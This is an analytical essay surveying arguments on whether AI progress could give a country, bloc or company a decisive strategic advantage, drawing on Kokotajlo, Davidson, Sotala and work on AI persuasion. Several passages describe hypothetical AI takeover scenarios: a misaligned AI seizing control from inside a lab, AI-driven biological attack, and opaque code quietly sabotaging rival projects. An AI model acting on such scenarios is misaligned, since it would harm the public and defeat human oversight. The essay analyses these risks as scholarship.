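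The reasons behind the prediction seem weaker than the prediction itself. In a September 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasting isn't like chess, where a large amount of computation gives AI a decisive advantage. But computation seems to be a large part of what has made AI competitive at forecasting. According to Telling the Future, an AI can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour and ground nearly every step of a forecast in historical data where a person would rely on judgment. If the limit is close, AI should now level off near the best human teams. A further large improvement would be strong evidence against their view.

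The guide also makes the prediction harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that people who use AI tools should count as the human side, so that progress in AI improves both sides. This is reasonable if the question is whether people will become useless. But a team that may consult the best AI forecaster can copy its answers, so it will never do much worse than the AI. The original wording, which refers to "simple automated tools", offers a clearer test.

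AI that only matches human forecasters may still change who has access to good forecasts. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten, whereas AI can answer many questions cheaply. So far this seems to be spreading access rather than concentrating it, because several competing start-ups sell such forecasts and general-purpose chatbots are only about six months behind them. That could change if one actor kept a much better system to itself. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of one start-up said he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

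### Can AI talk people into anything?

On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They criticised earlier tests in which people gave up nothing by agreeing with the AI, or gave up a £20 bonus that went to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so a donation doesn't show that anyone has acted against their interests.

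The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted about a neutral topic.

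Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen their topics, received payment for about eight hours of preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Several companies' models achieved this, so no single developer had a secret method.

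Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI stayed about 4 points ahead. Normally the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

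None of this tests the prediction as worded, because people can change their minds about a policy without giving anything up or acting against their interests. The last experiment comes closer, since participants could give away real money. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised this kind of test, and their objection still holds. The prediction hasn't been refuted, mainly because nobody has properly tested it, and an ethical test would be difficult to design.

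Their broader claim that people are already near the limit of persuasion has held up less well. They might reply that the AI won only by typing faster, and they did allow for minor human limitations such as limited patience. But an organisation that wants to influence millions of people would value speed and stamina above almost anything else.

The prediction also leaves out some of what matters for political power. Campaigns need to change voters' minds on questions where their interests are unclear, and rarely have to persuade them to harm themselves. On such questions, 48 per cent of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. These figures may not carry over to an election, because most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, and rival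 campaigns could use similar AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such contests could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful systems. An advantage would therefore last only if one side could keep the other from using comparable AI, which is one reason to take Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about monopoly seriously.

### Critics and replies

Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". *AI as Normal Technology* allows that AI might eventually be able to do every task people do today. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that the label is wrong if gradual progress leads to AI that can replace people in most of their activities. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded the point about the name. They wrote in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who regard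 AI as exceptional. They also expect human work to change as machines take over particular tasks, so they don't think automating today's tasks would make people superfluous.

In his lecture, Narayanan considered a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He called this dystopian even if the systems had exactly the goals their designers intended, and said that preventing it would take hard political work. He therefore treats human control partly as something he wants people to fight for, and he admits they may fail. They are less likely to succeed if those who profit from giving up control are also the most powerful.

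The writer Scott Alexander raised a more basic objection. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years, and he was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about AI that improves itself. They replied in the AI as Normal Technology guide that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside its technical design. They also thought researchers were nowhere near achieving self-improvement. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself.

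By July 2026 Narayanan was stating the condition more prominently. He defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement, made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still expected the external obstacles to hold, and he distinguished modest self-improvement, such as automatically testing many small changes to a model, from replacing the creativity of the world's AI researchers. The qualification is sensible, but it makes the normal-technology view less reassuring to anyone who thinks AI is likely to replace that creativity.

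In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the economic half of the thesis that AI is a normal technology but rejected the half about safety. He thought AI had so far affected jobs as an ordinary general-purpose technology would, but that its dangers were not ordinary, because new and harmful abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect. In his view, this could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

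Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never relied on slow adoption to protect society from misuse. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, so the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They pointed out that automated tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years and are freely available, yet these tools became mainly defensive because defenders used them too. Still, they expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

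This reply clarifies their position, but it also narrows what we can infer about power from the speed limits. Someone trying to seize power may be more like an attacker than a factory owner installing electric motors. A group that used AI to break into its rivals' computers, or to replace officials who might disobey it, would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Its success would depend on how well its opponents could defend themselves and how far ahead it was when it began.

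## The case that a modest technical lead can become decisive

Anyone who tried to seize power with AI would need a lead over the people who could stop them. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a few months could be enough, even if AI progress is gradual. For the sake of argument, he accepted a forecast he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then put the chance that a single AI project could take over the world, if it chose to, at 30 per cent or more.

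He didn't expect a group of people to use such an advantage for conquest. He feared that an AI with harmful goals might take over from inside the leading project. He also thought that well-intentioned developers might use their lead to help the United Nations stop unauthorised attempts to build AGI.

He starts from the claim that, in the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should have the same effect. He argues that leads of that length are common and that a developer could probably keep one for the few years that matter. A few months after writing this, he found a serious mistake in his argument that a developer could keep its lead, though he still stood by the rest.

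### What a 30-year lead was worth

Kokotajlo compared countries on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about nine games in ten. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He also thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier.

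He admits that he is no historian, but he offers some evidence. By 1860, one iron-hulled steamship could have beaten one of the best fleets of 1850. In a dogfight against planes 30 years older, a fighter's main limit would be its ammunition. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it. No country conquered everything because several were always close to the most advanced technology at the same time.

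Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more recent example in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He estimates that the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. However, the coalition had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and it left Saddam Hussein in power.

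One reader objected that a German army sent back from 1939 to 1910 would soon have stopped working. Even in 1939, Germany depended on imported fuel and other supplies, some from the Soviet Union. Tsarist Russia couldn't have provided the same goods, and the industry of 1910 couldn't have produced enough fuel and steel of the necessary quality. Kokotajlo replied that the Germans would have overrun western Europe before their economy collapsed, or converted it within a year or two. The reader thought the tanks would have run out of petrol before then.

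Nobody can settle this, and a real leader would have built up its supplies along with its weapons. But the objection does apply to a leader that relies on foreign suppliers. An AI developer needs advanced chips, and few countries can make the chips or the machines that produce them. A country could be years ahead in AI research and still be vulnerable to an embargo.

The reader also brought up Afghanistan, where far better equipped American forces drove the Taliban from power within weeks in 2001. The Taliban returned in 2021. A 30-year lead may therefore be enough to win battles but not to rule a country, let alone the world.

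### Why a few months might be enough

If the world progresses ten times as fast, three years bring as much progress as 30 did before. At 100 times the old pace, that much takes less than four months. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe what this could do to armed forces. In their example, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. When the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deploys, the science is already 50 years beyond what anyone would have expected by the end of that submarine's working life.

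The example also points to a weakness in the conversion, because submarines take years to build and a design has no military use until then. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made all older battleships obsolete. Britain had to replace most of its own fleet, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. A leader only a few months ahead would have even less time to build, unless construction sped up as much as research. The conversion is more plausible for software, which the leader can copy and use at once.

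Pruet and colleagues distinguish AI that improves gradually as developers spend more from AI that improves abruptly, and they associate decisive small leads with the abrupt case. Kokotajlo argues that a small lead could also be decisive under smooth growth, if that growth is so fast that a rival six months behind is fighting with obsolete technology.

Leads of the required length are not unusual. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years to match the American bomb. Kokotajlo thought a gap of about a year was normal for technology projects, especially very well-funded ones. Leading AI developers are often only months apart, but his range for the required lead begins at less than four months.

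### How a leader might protect its lead

A project can outrun the rest of the world without making more discoveries than everyone else combined, as Kokotajlo showed with a simple model. In the model, each project either publishes a discovery, so that everyone can use it, or hoards it for its own use. Suppose the world has published 10,000 discoveries, the leader has hoarded 300 and its nearest rival has hoarded 200. The leader can then use 10,300 discoveries and the rival 10,200, although other people made most of them. If the leader keeps hoarding faster than the rival, the gap grows.

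The leader has to prevent leaks for this to work. Britain failed to keep its industrial methods at home, but Kokotajlo thinks an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project does. He also expects leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because spies would still have to infiltrate organisations and employees would still change jobs at roughly the usual rate. If a secret typically lasts two years, a project that does 20 years' worth of research in that time can build up many advances before anyone copies them.

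A commenter in the 2025 discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggested that once AI systems do the research, there may be no people left who know the important secrets, and a human spy can't join a team that consists entirely of software. That would differ from steam power, whose secrets thousands of mechanics knew. But in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that a rival could steal a finished AI researcher, because it is software, by copying its trained parameters. Samuel Slater could take to America only what he remembered of the cotton trade, whereas someone who stole a model would get the results of years of secret research at once, though not necessarily the skill to improve on them.

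Hoarding is also expensive, because a developer that doesn't sell its best technology loses income that its competitors can earn and reinvest. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies often go years without making a profit. DeepMind had never made one when he was writing, and relied on money from its parent company. But in an economy growing as fast as he assumes, an investor who can fund the largest project one year may be unable to afford it three years later. A government could solve this problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project. A company might be able to keep both its income and its secrets by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works.

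Another obstacle is that rivals might share their discoveries with one another and withhold them from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people who talk face to face. If it depends more on chips and electricity, a coalition could pool those. He added that a successful coalition would itself have a decisive advantage, and that a few people would probably control it. Even if he is right, a coalition of many countries would have to satisfy more people than a single company does.

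Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the transition, with the first of them a year ahead, and that spying, sales and leaks would cut its lead to six months. He thought six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, making a takeover reasonably likely. Those figures require progress at 30 to 300 times the industrial-era pace. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years, so at the slower end of Christiano's forecast the leader would fall well short of a 30-year lead.

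### The mistake about keeping a lead

In early 2021 Kokotajlo published a correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that only the leader has and the time its rivals would need to reach its present position. When everyone speeds up, rivals need less time to find any given number of ideas, so the leader can have more ideas that its rivals lack even as its lead in time shrinks. Many readers had criticized this part of the argument, but he wrote that none had noticed the mistake.

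Suppose the world finds 100 useful ideas a year, so a three-year lead is 300 ideas and a decisive lead of 30 years is 3,000. Progress then becomes ten times faster, and the world finds 1,000 ideas a year. The leader's 300 ideas now equal only 0.3 years of progress, and the leader still needs another 2,700 for a decisive lead. If it alone finds 30 per cent of all new ideas and keeps them secret, it gains 300 a year and needs nine years. If its share is 10 per cent, it needs 27 years. In practice the wait would be longer, because rivals would rediscover some of the ideas.

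The time needed to turn the 300 ideas into 3,000 depends on both the pace of progress and the leader's share:

| New ideas worldwide per year | Leader hoards 10% | Leader hoards 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 270 years | 90 years |
| 1,000 | 27 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | 0.9 years |

Faster progress makes a lead decisive sooner, but it doesn't reduce the amount of progress that has to happen first. That amount depends on the share of the world's progress that the leader makes and keeps to itself. If that share is 30 per cent, the world has to find 9,000 ideas before the lead becomes decisive, which is 90 years' worth at the original pace. If it is 10 per cent, the world has to find 27,000, or 270 years' worth.

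Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same pattern holds if all projects hoard everything they find. If the leader produces only 10 per cent of its progress itself and gets the rest from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks greatly. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

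A rival that also hoards makes it even harder for the leader to pull ahead. Suppose progress is ten times faster, the leader hoards 30 per cent of new ideas and its closest rival hoards 25 per cent. The leader then gains only 50 ideas a year on that rival and needs 54 years to get 3,000 ahead of it, so the leader could be far ahead of the general public while the rival is still close behind.

The leader's share might change. In Kokotajlo's model, a project progresses faster if it has access to more ideas. That effect is small if the leader has 10,300 ideas and its rival 10,200, but it could be large if the hoarded ideas were the ones that automate research. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a similar pattern in whole economies, where early leads normally fade but even modest ones grow once feedback passes a critical threshold. Kokotajlo also listed other ways for a leader to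 increase its share. A well-known leader attracts talent and investment, more users may provide more data, and big companies can lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

He also suggested that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. In the invented example, this holds if progress is 100 times faster than before, because the company then needs less than a year. If progress is only ten times faster, the company needs nine years, and a great deal could leak in that time. His guess therefore seems to require either very fast progress or a share of the research that keeps rising.

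The point about secrecy is the main part of the original argument that survives. If research speeds up and leaks don't, a leader can hoard more ideas before rivals get them. This was not possible when technology and the people who copied it moved at similar speeds. Replying to a reader of the review, Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He would say only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

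### Countries and companies

Large countries are much better placed than companies to make 30 per cent of the world's progress. To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano also expected such leads to take less and less time to develop if economic and technological progress accelerated. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* reports that he rejected the argument only for smaller actors such as companies.

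Christiano's earlier example of a billion-dollar team shows how much starting size matters. Such a team would have to double about 17 times to equal world output, while a country with a quarter of that output would have to double only twice. Growing a little faster than its rivals would not account for most of the growth a team that small would need to become decisive.

AI companies have become much larger since that exchange. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024. They think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. But $100 billion is only about a thousandth of world output, and it is split among many competing companies.

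Kokotajlo answered that he had never imagined a company fighting a war against the American government. He thought it might instead capture the government through AI-improved lobbying and activism and "maybe some skullduggery", and then use the country's resources as its own. Success would then depend less on the company's lead over other developers than on how easily it could turn a state's institutions against the state.

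### An advantage in one crucial ability

An actor might be far ahead of its rivals in one field and level with them in all the others. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala asked which abilities an AI would need in order to dominate the world, and how good it would have to be at each. He concluded that some offensive ability must exceed society's ability to defend itself. People could assume that a vastly superhuman AI would have such an ability, which he thought explained why most earlier writers had concentrated on sudden takeoffs. A much more limited AI might also have one.

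Sotala's example is an AI that is better at biological warfare than people are at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It doesn't need to excel at anything else. It releases diseases that devastate society, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technologies first because law and bureaucracy don't slow them down. Defenders also have to stop every attack, since a single success may be enough. If attack is this much easier, a small technical lead could be decisive. But Schneier adds that society has mostly won so far, because attackers couldn't do enough damage to destroy it.

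An AI that destroyed civilisation could not survive afterwards if it still relied on power stations that people ran. But Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, expected firms to automate more and more work because machines are cheaper and make fewer mistakes. An AI might then need people less and less, and it could acquire much of its power without attacking anyone.

The example applies less well to people who want power, because a government that released a deadly disease would endanger its own citizens, whereas software can't fall ill. Sotala similarly argues that an actor can use a weapon more freely if it harms only the actor's opponents. People who want to rule would therefore need something more selective, such as the ability to disable enemy computers without damaging their own.

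Another problem is that ease of attack does not imply dominance. If attackers have a large advantage, a rival slightly behind the leader can probably attack too. Each might then be able to destroy the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union could during the Cold War. A small edge becomes a lasting advantage only if the leader can also stop the rival from striking back.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, later introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage that is not decisive but is enough to cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. He thought competition could make AI systems act before they were capable of more. If two systems could each take over the world given enough time, the one that waits risks letting the other act first. Either might therefore attack despite a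 poor chance of success because it expects its chances to get worse. Gradual progress with several close competitors could make such attacks more likely, though most would not give anyone lasting power.

In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google comes to dominate the world without an open attack. It lets an AI adviser guide its strategy and, by following the advice, becomes too powerful for society to stop. Along the way, code that few people can understand quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. Such sabotage would be one answer to Kokotajlo's mistake, because a leader with a small share of the world's progress could slow down everyone else's.

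A leader could also be able to stop its rivals but choose not to. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union could not retaliate effectively against an American nuclear attack, first because it had no bomb and then because it had no good way of delivering one. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that some senior American officers wanted a preventive war, but that the idea never got beyond a planning exercise. Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner could plausibly bring itself to use it. By this definition, a weapon that would kill millions might be decisive for a dictator but not for a democracy whose voters would not accept those deaths.

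## The case that one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by producing far more than all other countries combined, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He called the argument speculative and set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. He tentatively concluded that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to keep others from copying its technology.

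### How growth could feed on itself

In recent history, output has grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. When two countries grow at the same rate, their shares of their combined output stay the same. At 3 per cent a year, economies of size 30 and 10 would reach about 67 and 22 after 27 years, and the larger would still produce 75 per cent of the total.

Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all the work people do. A country can already invest its output in more machines, but it can't quickly add workers. If chips and robots do the work, buying more of them adds labour. More output then pays for more labour, which produces more output, and growth may become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

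He illustrates this with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. If k is 1/900, an economy with an output of 30 initially grows at 3.3 per cent a year and one with an output of 10 at 1.1 per cent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
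|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 90 | 12.9 | 87.5% |
| 27 | 300 | 14.3 | 95% |

By year 27 the larger economy is growing at 33 per cent a year and the smaller one at 1.6 per cent. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 30, so it can only apply until growth reaches some limit.

The larger country doesn't have to be better at anything. Both follow the same path, and the smaller one is always 60 years behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. Davidson shows that a much shorter lead would be enough. If one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, output doubles seven times in 14 years, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

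### Why the leader needs half the world economy

The equation treats each country as if it were alone. Countries that trade benefit from one another's resources and inventions, so Davidson thinks the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, it would correspond to the economy of 10 in the example, and the rest of the world to the economy of 30.

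Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It could then pull ahead even if it refused to trade, so it could also insist on trade terms that preserved its lead.

He thinks an AI lead might take one country past this threshold. An eightfold rise, like the one he attributes to Britain, would give the United States about 70 per cent of world output or China about two-thirds. A threefold rise, which is closer to what Britain achieved in the age of steam, would give the United States roughly half or China slightly less.

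A bloc could start much closer. Davidson puts the combined share of the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia at about 50.5 per cent. Without Australia, the bloc would fall below half. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could separate leading countries from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did. It also describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar.

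### Losing foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an American firm without access to them would have to repeat years of ASML's work. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very costly. But he argues that even if it cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that kept it ahead.

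The sacrifice is easier to justify when the economy is growing quickly. An economy that fell to a third of its former output would need about 37 years to recover at 3 per cent annual growth, but only about 19 months if it doubled every year. A government might accept 19 months of hardship in return for permanent dominance, but it would be very unlikely to accept 37 years.

Davidson's reply also assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose a leader with 60 per cent of world output shrinks to a third of its size, while the others, who still have ASML, shrink only to two-thirds of theirs. The leader's share then falls to about 43 per cent, and it loses the majority it was relying on.

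### Why copying is the hardest obstacle

Davidson is least sure of his answer to the objection that other countries could copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, while countries behind it can learn from what it sells and publishes. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technologies. Even an announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that gets better results by reasoning for longer, it published a graph of this effect, and Davidson thinks the graph made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the output of a model they pay to use, or buy a chip or a robot and take it apart.

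If followers get most new technology this way, their growth depends more on the world's knowledge than on their own size. That removes the reason the larger economy grew faster in the equation.

Commercial incentives also make it easier for other countries to copy new technology. An American company that sells a new technology abroad keeps the revenue, while the United States as a whole loses relative position. A government trying to outgrow the world would have to ban many profitable sales, or charge foreign buyers for the knowledge that leaks out with each sale. This would make the country poorer for a time, though its share of world output would eventually be larger.

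Geography makes it even harder for the United States to outgrow the rest of the world. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries, and AI that does only mental work is most valuable in combination with them. Davidson imagines German workers using American AI to learn how to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. A single American AI company might take most of the profit, but if several competed, German firms might keep it. If the US government banned such sales, customers could turn to Chinese AI.

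Davidson therefore doubts that a country would outgrow the rest of the world just by letting its companies pursue their own interests. It would need a deliberate and well-coordinated effort, and many Americans would object to making the world poorer to exclude other democracies. He sees two ways such an effort might still happen. A small group could seize power, use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and block any trade that helped other countries catch up. Alternatively, the United States and its allies could keep AGI from authoritarian countries, going further than today's export controls on chips, or China could lead a similar bloc. Davidson thinks the allied bloc is the most likely, but its members would have to keep agreeing to give up sales.

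Kokotajlo argues that leaks won't speed up as much as research, which could help the leading country stay ahead. But AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. The leader can count on slow copying only while other countries lack comparable AI.

### The danger of setting a precedent

Suppose 100 people each control 1 per cent of the world economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer an arrangement in which no group outgrows the rest.

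Davidson suggests that members of a bloc might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other replies more convincing, that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and that a single country's government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

The reply about governments doesn't help the allied bloc, the group most likely to need it. On Davidson's figures, the United States would produce just under half of the bloc's output. Together, the United States and Britain would produce a majority and could outgrow the remaining allies. Those allies would have good reason to keep some trade with outsiders, which would give the outsiders a way to catch up.

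### Resources in space

Even a huge economic lead may not last. Suppose the United States reaches 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it will run out of important things to discover, its growth will slow, and others will catch up. Davidson's growth argument therefore doesn't by itself show that a country could gain an advantage its rivals cannot undo.

He answers that the leader could use its temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured the rest could in principle be around a billion times larger. If the leader took 90 per cent of this energy while it had 90 per cent of world output, other countries could later match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

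Space could also make a modest lead larger. A country with 60 per cent of world output might take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's energy if the first to arrive could claim nearly everything. Davidson leaves open whether this is possible. Other countries might foresee this and resist, or they might accept a promise that the leader would respect their sovereignty. If each country took only a share proportional to its output, expansion into space would leave existing inequalities unchanged. Either way, capturing this energy requires industry on a vast scale beyond the Earth.

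### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson argues that it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being first to automate its own research, and keep it by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's best mental labour, but would still need factories, machines and robots.

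Davidson estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. He imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can build copies of itself, and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson expected capital to double only about once a year when AGI first arrives. At that rate, the $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months.

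He later added that the company's AI might first rapidly improve its own software, so the company would start from something much better than AGI. That AI could design robots that multiply faster. This makes the scenario more plausible, but also closer to the sudden jump in Bostrom's argument.

A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would teach others too much. Its great weakness is that it has to operate inside a country, whose government would notice a private firm acquiring enough industry to threaten the government. Davidson assumes the company somehow keeps the government from intervening, which seems at least as difficult as building the robots.

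### Would growth really accelerate?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth greatly. He explained why he disagrees in an earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). He pointed out that growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. The theory he favours attributes this to a feedback loop in which new ideas increased output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. If AI can replace people in research and production, more output could again lead to more minds producing ideas. He defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and judged it plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

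Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set out the mathematics in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. In their model, output is Y = A K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can increase, which now includes AI workers. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Doubling the resources for research also improves technology, but because ideas get harder to find, it eventually raises productivity by only about 25 per cent on the estimate they use. Doubling both K and research resources therefore multiplies output by about 2.5, which leaves more to invest in the next round, so growth accelerates. Growth accelerates for any β above 0.68. At exactly 0.68, doubling the inputs only doubles output, and growth stays exponential.

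They also find that growth could exceed 30 per cent a year without any new technology if an AI that replaced one worker cost about $15,000 and the economy invested a fifth of its output. The $15,000 figure excludes the cost of a robot body and depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If the true amount is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they assumed.

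Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all human tasks. They assess nine counterarguments and think each is unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. They estimate that limits on land and energy would still allow output to grow at least a hundredfold, which would be more than enough for Davidson's leader to outgrow the rest of the world. In the worked example, the larger economy has over 99 per cent of total output by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

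Their answer to the counterargument that regulation will hold AI back helps him less. They doubt it could do so for long, partly because England failed to stop its industrial technology from spreading abroad. If governments are that bad at restricting a valuable technology, growth may well explode, but the leading country will also struggle to keep the technology to itself.

### What the economy can't do without

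The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, thought growth of 30 per cent a year very unlikely, because the activities that improve slowly come to dominate the economy and hold back its growth. One of his examples is farming. A farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester, and agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a few per cent because food became cheap as farming improved.

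Jones also doubted that more machines would always help. Doubling the number of self-driving cars in a city wouldn't get anyone to work faster, and might make traffic worse. Faster travel requires new inventions, which require experiments that take time. He also expected resistance from workers and owners who stood to lose. But he found a decade of such growth more plausible than a century, and a decade might be enough for Davidson's argument. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 30 per cent a year for ten years while the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent, its share would rise to about 77 per cent.

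Newer work puts numbers on the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, whose first author is Charles Jones, assume that tasks are "weak links": every task is essential, and no amount of one can fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

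(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With their preferred value of 0.3, infinitely productive AI for mental work, which they take to be a third of the economy, raises output by only 18 per cent.

"If nothing else changes" matters a great deal here. Workers and machines that AI made unnecessary could move to the remaining tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume in a similar calculation. If they were equally productive there, the gains would be much larger:

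| Share of costs that AI takes over | Output multiplied by, if nothing moves | Output multiplied by, if everything freed moves |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 |
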